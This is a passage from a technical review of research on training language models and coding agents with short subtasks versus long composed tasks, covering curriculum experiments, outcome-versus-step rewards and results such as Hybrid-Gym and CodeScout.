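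The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that training on single steps isn't enough, though Motwani and colleagues' experiments with chained maths problems suggest this is true. In a real network, the same parameters affect every step. Practice at step 3 probably helps with step 4, which would make short exercises more useful than the theorem implies. Training on later steps could also damage earlier skills, which the proof assumes won't happen.

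Rajaraman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption, that every step follows the same rule. They show that a model can learn long tasks if it can already complete short blocks of steps reasonably often and a program can check the results. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a five-step block about a third of the time. The advantage of gradually longer tasks is more believable because such different assumptions support it.

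Neither result removes the need for full-length tasks. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum ends with them, and someone has to supply a checkable result at every length. A computer can generate endless chains of maths problems, but website projects that take an hour, a day, a week and two months are much harder to produce.

### When a final score is enough

A score for a whole task can contain more information than it seems to. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed collection of attempts, each with a single total score, and assume that each total is the sum of unknown contributions from the steps. Their method finds the contributions that best fit the totals and uses them as step scores.

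Suppose a project's score depends on whether the programmer writes a test first and whether they make a small fix or a full rewrite. Projects with a test and a small fix score 8, those with a test and a rewrite score 5, and those with no test and a small fix score 6. A project with no test and a rewrite should score 5 + 6 − 8 = 3, although nobody has tried that combination. This calculation works only if the effects of the two choices add up.

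The data must cover the relevant behaviour, but they don't have to include a complete example of the best attempt. Imagine 20 choices between two options, where past programmers picked each option half of the time. Each good choice appears in half of the records, but all 20 appear together in only about one in a million. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the earlier ones, the records only need to cover the individual choices. Jia and colleagues prove that outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. In the paper's guarantee, the number of records grows with the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would require 1,000 times as many records.

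This result is compatible with the argument about late rewards because the two concern different situations. Motwani and colleagues' model has to produce its own successes, and a step counts only if all the earlier ones were right. Only one in 87 attempts is still correct after step 20, so a fixed collection of attempts contains very few good final steps, and scoring each step wouldn't add any. Step scores help when the model keeps making new attempts, because credit for the early steps makes them more reliable, so later attempts get further.

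The equivalence can be less useful for language models. Jia and colleagues point out that if the model's situation includes all the text so far, covering individual steps amounts to covering entire attempts. Two attempts that differ by one early word never reach exactly the same situation again. The result is more useful when different histories lead to the same situation, such as when two agents arrive at identical code and only the code matters from then on.

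*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that collect data as they learn. Final scores are again almost as good as step scores if some fixed set of data could cover everything the model might do. But final scores can be far worse even when a task has only two steps. In one such task constructed in the paper, the reward depends on d unknown numbers, and the number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as d² with step scores but exponentially in d with final scores.

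Developers can sometimes score steps from final results by having a model finish the same task many times from different points. If 3 out of 10 attempts pass the tests when they start before the agent searches for the reservation code, and 6 out of 10 pass when they start after it has found the code, the search scores +0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding such changes in the success rate favours the same best behaviour as rewarding the final result. Rewarding the success rate itself, here 0.6, can favour the wrong behaviour. The method is practical only when a computer can copy the code and run the tests again.

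### Choosing the pieces

All the theorems that favour smaller steps assume that somebody already knows a correct way to split the task. Whoever supplies the running results for the parity puzzle must know the secret positions, which are the puzzle's solution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on engineers' knowledge of how driving divides into parts. Motwani and colleagues know where each piece ends because they build long problems by joining short ones, yet even they call the definition of a step "currently vague". Rajaraman and colleagues chose tasks that a learner can split at any point.

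If a task is split the wrong way, a model can learn every subtask perfectly and get no better at the whole task. Suppose a developer doesn't know that the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and divides the eight bits into neighbouring pairs, starting with positions 1 and 2. A model could easily learn to say whether each pair contains an odd number of ones. But only one bit in each pair affects the final answer, and the pair's result doesn't reveal that bit's value. Even with all four results correct, the model still has exactly a one-half chance of guessing the final answer.

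Software developers are in a better position because decades of practice have shown that functions, tests and reviews are useful units of work. But Wies and colleagues leave open how few subtasks would be enough and which tasks need splitting. The right subtasks are hardest to identify in the least familiar parts of a project, such as finding out what the salon needs, and may become clear only after someone has built the site.

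## Whether models trained on parts can do the whole

Theorems about simplified learners can't show how much a real language model gains on long tasks from practicing short ones. Several groups have tested this by training copies of the same model on atomic tasks, composed tasks or both. An atomic task is the smallest task that exercises one skill by itself. A composed task requires several such skills, and its later steps depend on earlier results.

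### Chains of school maths problems

Motwani and colleagues tested their case for gradually longer tasks on Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Their atomic tasks were word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They made composed tasks by using the answer to one problem in the next.

In one of their examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. In the next problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, or $100. A girl has half the price and receives $15 and $30 from her family, so she needs $5 more. In the last problem, James writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages in a year. The model gets credit only for this final number.

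The table gives the percentage of chains that each version of the model solved. The first row is pⁿ, where p is the untrained model's accuracy on single problems. All the trained versions used RL with about the same total computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if errors were independent | 82.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| No extra training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
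| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The untrained model did far worse on chains than it would have if its success on each problem were independent. After solving the first problem of a pair, it solved the second only about 42% of the time (35.1 ÷ 82.8), although it solved nearly 83% of such problems on their own.

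One cause is that single problems give no practice in carrying a number from one problem to the next. In a sample answer to a chain of five problems, the model correctly worked out that Peter paid $20 for popsicles and ice cream. The next problem used that 20 as a number of gallons of root beer, but the model divided it by four and continued with 5. After several more mistakes, it gave a final answer of −20 instead of 25.

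Some of the shortfall may arise because putting one answer into the next problem changes that problem's numbers, which could make it harder. Motwani and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and more advanced problems. They kept every number the same but expressed one of them in terms of the previous answer, so that a 7 might become "the previous answer minus 3". The model solved 74.0% of single problems and 52.6% of pairs, close to the 54.8% expected if success on each problem were independent. It still fell short on chains of three, solving 29.4% against an expected 40.5%. Because the second experiment also used a larger model, we can't tell whether the size or the unchanged numbers closed most of the gap.

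Training on single problems is the most direct test of the case for small actions. It made the model better at single problems but raised its accuracy on pairs by only two percentage points. The result was similar for Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another company. Training on single problems raised its accuracy on pairs from 11.8% to 13.3%, while further training on pairs raised it to 35.1%.

Training only on chains of five didn't help with chains of three or more. The untrained model solved fewer than 4% of the longest chains, so it had few successes to learn from. The random mixture contained the same lengths as the gradual version but left the model much worse at pairs than before, so something may have gone wrong with that run.

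In the gradual version, the model trained on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. Much of the benefit came early. After training on pairs, the model solved 56.2% of pairs, and its accuracy on chains of five had tripled from 2.1% to 6.3%. After training on chains of four, it solved 9.2% of chains of five, and practising those directly added only 0.6 points. So short exercises prepared the model for longer ones, as long as they required it to use one result in the next step. But even the best version solved only 9.8% of chains of five, compared with the 47% expected if its errors were independent.

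Another of their experiments tested training with fewer long examples. The standard curriculum used 100 examples of each length from one to four problems. The alternative used 200 single problems, 125 pairs, 50 chains of three and only 25 chains of four. The model trained on the alternative processed 32% more text during training and solved 15.5% of chains of four, compared with 16.6% for the model trained on the standard curriculum. At least on this small scale, extra computation replaced three quarters of the longest examples with little loss of accuracy.

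The gradual curriculum also helped on some tasks other than chains of school problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half problems out of 30 to about three. Training on single problems raised it only to 6.9%. On a set of logic puzzles, the gradual curriculum raised accuracy from 22.9% to 47.1%, while single-problem training lowered it to 12.4%. Gains on long-document tests were small (from 35.0% to 37.9% on one), and accuracy on a geometry test fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

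Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use rare successful behaviour more often. To test this, Motwani and colleagues gave each version of the model up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training. Even with that many attempts, the untrained model didn't come close to matching the one trained on the curriculum, and the version trained on single problems did no better than the untrained one. If the curriculum had only made rare successes more common, the untrained model should have nearly caught up. The test can't rule out solutions that the untrained model would find once in 10,000 attempts, but an ability that rare has almost no practical use.

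### Repeating, switching and merging

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on tasks closer to programming. The models had to work out the result when a program changes a data structure, such as a list or a tree. An example of an atomic task is inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because programmers count positions from zero. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

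They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Both copies received the same number of RL steps and a reward only for a correct final answer. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For sequences, the length is both the number of operations and the starting size of the data structure.

The tests had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model repeated one skill, such as inserting items one after another. Training on single insertions only marginally improved performance on these sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

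The second level mixes insertions and deletions, so the model has to switch skills while keeping track of the current state. At this level, training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, no matter how many switches they contained. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

At the hardest level, the work divides into branches that the model later has to merge. The model builds a tree that records, for each stretch of a list, the largest total of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the list [3, −2, 5, −1], the best run in the left half totals 3 and the best in the right half totals 5, but the best overall crosses the middle and totals 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. To find it, the model adds the largest total of a run ending at the right edge of the left half (1) to the largest total of a run starting at the left edge of the right half (5). It may have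 worked out one of these totals many lines before it merges them.

The models were nearly perfect at the separate operations in this task, even before training. But the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on the full task as the lists grew. The copy trained on full tasks did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply on longer lists.

The comparison has one bias in favour of sequences. Both copies had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contained at least five operations, so the copy trained on sequences practised many more operations. This could explain some of the difference at the first two levels, but not much of it at the third, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the separate operations.

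He and colleagues partly attribute their results to the situations that each kind of training includes. Suppose deletions made just after an insertion has rearranged a tree account for 10% of the steps in 20-step tasks but only 1% of the single exercises. A model could get 99.9% of the exercises right and still get 10% of these deletions wrong. Each task contains about two of them, so the model could fail up to 20% of tasks. If the exercises had included situations in the same proportions as the tasks, a model with the same accuracy on them would fail at most 2% of tasks.

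Higher accuracy on the exercises would reduce this risk, but some situations never occur in them. For example, when a task has two branches, the model has to decide which to work on next. An exercise with a single operation doesn't include that decision, so even a perfect score on the exercises doesn't guarantee that the model will make it correctly.

Transfer from whole sequences to single operations is easier because the first step of a sequence is itself a single operation. If a wrong first step always ruins the sequence, the model can't get more first steps wrong than whole sequences. This guarantee is weak, though, because a model that completes 40% of sequences could still get 60% of first steps wrong. The experiments are better evidence that practice on sequences preserves the separate skills.

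The advantage of sequence training carried over to trees with unfamiliar shapes, but much less to tasks that needed a new skill. One test described patients calling to book clinic appointments, and the model had to store their names and times in the kind of tree it had practised on. Accuracy rose only modestly, apparently because the model also had to recognise that the story described a familiar problem.

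He and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which a model answers a request by calling software functions. They trained one copy of the model on 300 requests that each needed one call. They trained another on 150 requests that needed several calls to the same function, such as looking up the weather in several cities, and 150 that needed calls to different functions. The copy trained on single calls did badly on requests that needed several, while the other did well on both kinds. But looking up the weather in Paris doesn't depend on the result for Rome, so this may test something simpler than composition. The first copy may just have learned to stop after one call, because it was only rewarded for making one.

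### When nobody says how the parts fit

In chains and sequences, the question specifies the next step. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could combine two mathematical skills without such instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 1,000 problems that each used one of the two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both at once.

In one case, the training problems asked for the greatest common factor of two whole numbers or for the roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asked for the greatest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first equals (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. A student who can find common factors and factor polynomials has the skills needed, but still has to realise that polynomials can have common factors too.

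RL greatly improved some of the separate skills. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, accuracy rose nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, accuracy mostly rose by a few points at best, and in the polynomial case it didn't rise at all. The two most successful pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gains shrank, and replacing both often removed or reversed them. Practice on parts can therefore help with an unfamiliar whole, but the choice of parts matters greatly.

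Some of the failures may come from weakness in a single skill rather than difficulty combining skills. Accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%. A model that fails about four out of five exercises in one skill will probably fail most problems that require that skill and another.

OMEGA also contains problems that look familiar but need a different method from the one in training. Accuracy on these mostly stayed near zero. On one type, about the rank of a matrix, the model scored 70% before this training, and training on the usual method lowered its score by 30 points. So exercises can also strengthen a habit that the model must drop for the larger task.

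### How much composed practice a model needs

These results suggest that models need some practice at combining skills, but trial and error might be enough for them to learn how. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model separate functions that transform strings of letters. If g writes a string twice and f reverses it, for example, then f(g("ab")) is "baba". The model first saw nested problems like this during RL, when it learned to solve them and could then solve new combinations. This suggests that a developer would need problems that combine skills and have checkable answers, but not worked solutions.

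Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result. They used an invented arithmetic with eleven numbers, in which counting returns to 0 after 10, so that 7 + 5 = 1. They also scrambled the numbers' names, which stopped their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from relying on sums it had seen before. A composed problem linked several small calculations, with each answer used in the next.

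Two versions of the model learned from worked solutions to ordinary problems of two to five steps, and one also saw worked solutions to two-part composed problems. Both were then trained with RL on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved a lot, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues'.

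One possible reason is that RL started with three-part problems. The version without composed examples had never solved a two-part problem, and the training didn't include any. The gradual curriculum for school maths would have started with two-part problems. The experiment shows that RL on fairly long chains can fail without some composed examples first, but starting with shorter chains might have made those examples unnecessary.

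Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gives a more general explanation based on two measurements of the model before RL begins: whether it can do each part when someone else combines them, and how often it produces a complete correct solution by itself. A model can score perfectly on the first and almost zero on the second.

RL has nothing to reinforce if no attempt succeeds, so two models that are equally good at the parts can gain very different amounts from it. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some versions reliably performed every part but gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. After training on a modest number of worked examples of combining the parts, the models occasionally succeeded, and RL then improved them substantially.

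This account fits the school maths results. The untrained model already solved 35% of pairs, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce and nobody had to write example solutions. The account may also explain why the two string and arithmetic experiments had different results, if Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes solved a nested problem by luck or because of earlier training and the other model didn't.

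Qu's distinction also suggests what a developer should do in each case. If the model sometimes completes the whole task, RL on that task may be enough. If it can do the parts but never the whole, it needs shorter tasks that combine parts, hints or some worked examples. If it can't do the parts, more practice on them makes sense, and this is where the case for subtasks is strongest. A developer can find out which case applies before paying for a large collection of subtasks or whole tasks.

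### Parts first, then the whole

One set of experiments provides good evidence for starting with parts. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions about invented people. One skill was recalling facts from the biographies it had trained on, and the other was reading facts that appeared only in the text accompanying the question. A composed question, which requires both skills, might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The editor's name is in the text, but the model has to recall who the partner is and what that person does.

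Supervised fine-tuning on the two skills separately led to 35% accuracy on composed questions of familiar types, 28% on new combinations of familiar relationships, and 24% on questions with a relationship that no training question had used. Fine-tuning directly on composed questions led to much higher accuracy on the first two groups (90% and 76%) but somewhat lower accuracy on the third (18%).

The order reversed more clearly after RL. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train several versions of the model on the same 12,800 composed questions. The version that had learned both separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy at every level of difficulty. Versions that had started with a few composed questions gained very little, though they had been about as accurate before RL. A version that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalise well either.

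The model that had first learned the parts improved noticeably with just 50 composed questions. With those 12,800, about 7% of the full collection, it matched the average accuracy of a model fine-tuned on all 181,000. If the same were true of long software projects, developers could spend most of their money on small exercises and buy only a few complete projects.

The separate skills in this experiment were larger than the word "atomic" suggests, though. Questions about remembered facts and questions about facts in the text both already required the model to follow two to five links, such as from a person to a business partner to that partner's job. So the model had practised joining steps before it saw a composed question, and only had to learn to switch between memory and text. It also answered a quarter to a third of composed questions correctly before RL, which by Qu's account is a very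 good starting point.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared practice on parts with practice on composed tasks. They used 24 string functions like those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to chains of three functions. It then solved 4.8% of unfamiliar chains of four. They gave one copy of this model 300 steps of RL on single functions and another copy 300 steps on chains of three. The copy trained on single functions then solved 14.8% of the chains of four, and the copy trained on chains of three solved 42.6%.

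Practice on single functions tripled the model's accuracy, but this model had already seen worked examples of chains, unlike the models in the school maths experiment. Practice on chains also improved the separate skills. In a related test, models saw only chains of three in both stages of training, and RL raised their accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over fine-tuning alone.

Kong and colleagues then removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL stage. When they put these back as isolated exercises, the model got better at using them alone but didn't learn to use them well in longer chains. Putting them back inside chains worked much better. This suggests that a batch of separate exercises may not be enough to teach a coding agent to use a new skill in larger tasks, even if the agent already combines its other skills well.

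Kong and colleagues also treated passing results between functions as a skill to be learned. In some problems the third function used only the first function's output, and in others it used the outputs of the first two. When they left one of these patterns out of RL, accuracy fell on problems that needed it. Short chains that used the pattern restored more of the lost accuracy than longer ones did. The model had to practise combining results, but the practice problems didn't have to be as long as the final task.

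Cheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on separate skills before RL, but Kong and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning on composed examples that covered every skill. Overlap between the two training stages may partly explain the difference. Kong and colleagues found that RL helped least with unfamiliar chains when it used the same combinations as fine-tuning, and most when it used completely different ones. Cheng and colleagues divided one collection of composed questions between the stages, so the models they fine-tuned on composed questions probably saw many of the same combinations again during RL and had little new to learn.

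Both studies support using RL to train the model on composed tasks, because imitation alone teaches composition poorly. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the parts-first model further on worked examples of composed questions, it did best on familiar questions. But on questions with unfamiliar relationships, RL gave more than twice the accuracy of this fine-tuning. Similarly, in tests with data structures, He and colleagues found that a model trained on worked solutions did well at the lengths it had trained on and much worse on longer problems, while RL carried over better. Some of the weakness that people attribute to small exercises may therefore come from training models to copy the solutions.

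### Choosing between known methods

The case for training on subtasks also depends on the model learning which approach to take. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiments provide some of the best evidence on this. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end. For example, if someone adds 3 to a number, then adds 1 and gets 9, working backwards gives 9 − 1 − 3 = 5.

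Either method could solve either kind of problem, but each method was much easier to use on one kind. The researchers taught one model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both methods, mixed at random so that half of the worked solutions used the method less suited to the problem. All three models were trained first on problems of two to five steps, then with RL on problems of six to nine steps.

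On these longer problems, the forward-only model's accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%. The backward-only model's rose from 24.5% to 50.8%, because it mastered the problems that suited its method and made no progress on the rest. The third model's rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. It learned which method suited each problem within about 40 training steps, then kept getting better at using the methods. The only feedback was whether the final answer was correct.

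This supports the premise that a model can learn to choose an approach, even from final scores alone. But the two models that had only one method each did not discover the other method, even though the model with both ended up far more accurate than either. By analogy, a coding agent that has seen several ways to organise a booking system might learn from results when to use each, but RL might not lead it to invent one it has never seen.

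The length of the practice problems mattered too. When the researchers used RL on problems of two to five steps instead, the mixed model reached only 60.0% on the longer ones. The other two models got worse, and the forward-only model fell from 57.0% to 48.0%. The short problems were enough for the mixed model to start choosing better methods, but the models had already practised them during fine-tuning and apparently had little else to learn from them.

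### Small models, artificial tasks and known splits

All these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than current coding agents. Combining skills may get easier as models grow. The 7-billion-parameter model's near-normal accuracy on pairs of maths problems is weak evidence for this, since it comes from a single comparison with different problems. Large models have also read millions of texts in which people combine skills, so a developer who trains one on small exercises isn't starting from separate parts the way these researchers tried to. By Qu's account, such a model may already complete enough larger tasks for RL to work.

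The tasks were also short and had exact answers. They were harsher than software development in one respect, because one wrong number usually ruined the result, whereas a programmer can run a test, notice a fault and repair it. In most other respects they were easier, since the requirements never changed halfway through, no early decision passed every check and then caused trouble weeks later, and each composed task fitted into a single answer.

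Composed examples were also very easy to make, because a program can join any two school maths problems by replacing a number in one with the answer to the other. Subtasks from work on a booking site are harder to join. Searching for the code that handles reservations produces, in part, an understanding of how that code works, and a program can't insert that understanding into the next exercise as it would a number.

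Above all, as in the theorems, the researchers knew how each task divided into parts, and they often told the model. The prompts for school maths chains list the problems in order and include instructions to use each answer in the next problem. Most of these experiments therefore test whether a model can carry out someone else's plan. OMEGA required the model to find the connection between two skills itself, and practising the parts helped little.

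Even Qu's method of deciding what training a model needs starts from a list of the skills the task requires, which people or a stronger model must supply. If a model completes a task but fails tests of the skills on the list, Qu advises first suspecting that the list or the tests are wrong, before drawing conclusions about the model. For a two-month project, a developer could easily leave out an important skill and not find out until a model that had passed every exercise failed to finish the project.

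## Coding agents and robots trained on smaller tasks

Real codebases are a harder test of training on parts than chains of school maths problems, because nobody has specified in advance which skills a job needs. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), perhaps the closest test of the idea so far, trained coding agents on four kinds of small exercise, then tested them on three kinds of larger job that the exercises didn't include.

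### What coding agents spend their actions on

The larger jobs were fixing reported faults, writing tests that reproduce them, and building a software library (code that other programs can use) from scratch. To find out what these jobs have in common, Xie and colleagues collected 200 successful trajectories for each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second model sorted every action into one of five components. The table gives each component's percentage of the actions.

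| Component | Fixing faults | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 6.0 | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Exploring the codebase | 49.1 | 40.3 | 27.3 |
| Running existing code | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Writing the solution | 12.7 | 16.2 | 53.8 |
| Checking the solution | 27.6 | 25.9 | 10.9 |

Reasoning, exploring and writing make up about 68% of the actions in the first two jobs and 82% in the third. An agent can take these actions without running the project's code. This matters because getting somebody else's project to run is often the hardest part of building a training task, and requires installing 26.5 other software packages on average.

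These shares don't measure how much depends on each action. Only 1.3% of the actions in building a library were reasoning, but one of those might settle a design that every later action relies on. Xie and colleagues also checked only 20 of the labels by hand, though they agreed with all 20.

### Four exercises for a few dollars

In the function-finding exercise, the agent gets a short description of a function, without its name or file, and has to find it in a project that contains 2,925 functions on average. For the salon's site, the description might be "decides whether a stylist is free at a given time". The agent writes an explanatory comment inside the function it chooses, and a program checks that it chose correctly and changed no code.

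Another exercise starts from a real bug report. The agent leaves a comment where it thinks the bug is, with a plan for fixing it. The automatic check only tests whether the comment is in a file that the real fix changed, so a useless plan in the right file would pass.

Tracing dependencies means finding every function or class in the project that a given function calls directly, and marking each one with a comment. A project may contain several functions with the same name, so a text search isn't enough. A standard code-analysis program supplies the correct answers.

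Only the function-writing exercise requires working code. Xie and colleagues delete a function's body, leave its description, and have the agent rewrite the body. They test the result in a small separate script, which needs only 2.1 other packages on average.

Their dataset contains 4,470 successful attempts at these exercises, from 762 projects. Setting up each one cost 0.07 cents on average, compared with 2.32 cents for SWE-smith, a dataset of complete repairs. These figures imply a 33-fold difference, but Xie and colleagues report a 16-fold one. At these rates, setting up all 4,470 cost about $3, compared with $116 for the 5,016 examples in SWE-smith.

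Both sums are tiny, but they exclude the cost of running the models that produced the examples, which was probably much higher. A successful attempt took 39 actions on average, and in the three exercises on finding code, Xie and colleagues kept only 3,918 examples from 6,100 starting tasks. The more useful saving is in engineering, because two prepared software environments were enough for all the exercises, while SWE-smith needed 128, one for each project. Needing only two environments made it practical to cover six times as many projects.

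### Results on larger jobs

Xie and colleagues used the examples to fine-tune the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. Before this training, the larger version fixed 35 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real reports from GitHub. Afterwards it fixed 162, although it had not been trained on any complete repairs.

The table compares SWE-Play with other training data for the same 32-billion-parameter model. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith contain only complete repairs, while SWE-Play includes examples of all three larger jobs. Scores are percentages.

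| Training data | Examples | Fixing faults | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Play | 704 | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Play | both sets | 33.6 | 21.0 | 15.5 |

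SWE-smith was clearly better for repairs, so a developer who wants a model to repair code and can get examples of repairs should probably train on them. But two of the three repair datasets made the model worse at writing tests than it was with no extra training, perhaps because it had learned to treat every request as a repair. Training on the small exercises nearly doubled its test-writing score. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the datasets differ in size and in the models that produced their examples.

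SWE-Play did about as well as the small exercises with less than a sixth as many examples. Its examples are longer, averaging 73 actions, but they total only about 51,000 actions, compared with 175,000 for the exercises. Models therefore seem to learn more per action from whole tasks when a developer has the right ones, but the exercises are easier to get. Combining the two gave the best results on tests and libraries.

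Building a library is the job closest to a whole project, and no dataset helped much with it. The exercises raised the score by about five points, compared with 25 for repairs.

Some of the improvement in repairs probably came from learning to operate the harness rather than from better programming. The untrained model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29% of its attempts, and the trained model did so in under 2%. Training also raised the share of attempts that edited the right file from 46% to 75%. The success rate among those attempts rose too, from about 15% to 43%, so finding the right file more often explains only part of the gain.

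### The smallest useful exercise

Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the exercises one at a time. After 500 examples of finding functions, the model fixed 12.8% of the faults, up from 1.8% and more than the 10.6% it fixed after 491 examples of complete repairs. Rewriting functions looks more like programming but raised the score only to 7.8%, and tracing dependencies raised it to 6.4%. Training on all four exercises together, with about nine times as many examples, raised it to 15.0%.

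They then varied the exercises to see which changes would make the exercises stop working, using 50 of the easier faults as a test. In one version, the agent did the same search for the function but reported its answer in a message instead of writing a comment in the code. It therefore never practised editing a file, and its performance on repairs collapsed.

Single-file programming problems didn't help much either. Xie and colleagues placed each problem in an otherwise empty project, so the agent used its usual tools but had nothing to search. Training on these problems helped less than training the agent to describe given functions in real projects, a much easier task. An even simpler exercise, renaming a function without updating the rest of the code, also helped less than writing descriptions.

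An exercise can be plentiful and easy to check but still too small to be useful. The exercises that worked required the agent to navigate a real codebase, make a decision, and change a file. Telling the agent exactly which line to replace removes the decision, which was probably the part worth practising.

Xie and colleagues also found that training on the longest quarter of their trajectories led to far more successful repairs than training on the shortest quarter. The longest quarter contained more actions in total and probably harder problems, so length itself may not be the reason.

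The exercises in this study averaged 27 to 52 actions, depending on the type, while complete repairs in the three competing datasets took 27 to 40. The exercises are smaller in scope and easier to set up and check, but an agent works on them for about as long. The results therefore show that practice on part of a job can replace practice on a whole job of similar length, but not that minutes of practice can replace months.

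Training on longer records isn't always better, though. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate long records of another model working by typed commands. They varied how much of each record they used for training, and gave the trained model eight attempts at each test task.

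| Tokens kept from each record | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 10 |
| About 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 22 |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 35 |
| About 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 51 |

The model trained on the shortest openings tended to stop before it had finished, while the one trained on the longest kept working when it no longer needed to. Dang and colleagues think the later parts of records are harder to learn from because they differ so much from one another. For example, by its hundredth command, an agent may be in a situation that no other record contains.

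The best method was to train on short openings first, then on the longer continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using only half of the long continuations still gave 122 and took 23% less time than training on everything. As with the chains of maths problems, the model did well when trained on many short examples and then on fewer long ones. But an opening cut from a complete record isn't a subtask with a goal of its own, and somebody had to produce the complete record first.

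### Copying a model that can already do the job

The main weakness of the Hybrid-Gym results as evidence for training on parts is that the examples came from models that could already do a good deal of whole-task work. These were two Claude models and Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models being trained. Their attempts at finding a function also show how to narrow a search, recover from a failed command and decide when to stop, and a smaller model can learn all of this by imitation.

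When Xie and colleagues trained the smaller model on successful attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini, it got worse at repairs. o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and acted in the next, and the smaller model learned to write reasoning without ever using its tools. Joining each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it fixed the problem. The exercises and answers stayed the same, so the result depended on o3-mini's habit of separating reasoning from action, which the exercises didn't test.

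Hybrid-Gym therefore shows that small exercises are a cheap way to pass skill from a strong model to a weak one, but not that a model could become good at whole jobs by training on the parts alone. This limit matters most to the leading AI companies, which may have no stronger model to copy.

A model can learn at least one subtask of code repair by trial and error, without help from a stronger model. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models with 4 and 14 billion parameters to find the files and functions that a repair would change, and scored each answer against the real repair. The smaller model's score for finding the right functions rose from 13 to 37 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

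They also measured how much agents improve at complete repairs when told where to look before they start. With perfect locations, taken from the real repairs, a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 13.4% to 19.6%, and a 30-billion-parameter agent's rose from 45.2% to 52.0%. The larger agent therefore still failed at nearly half of its repairs, even with perfect locations. With locations from the trained 14-billion-parameter model, its success rate rose to only 46.0%.

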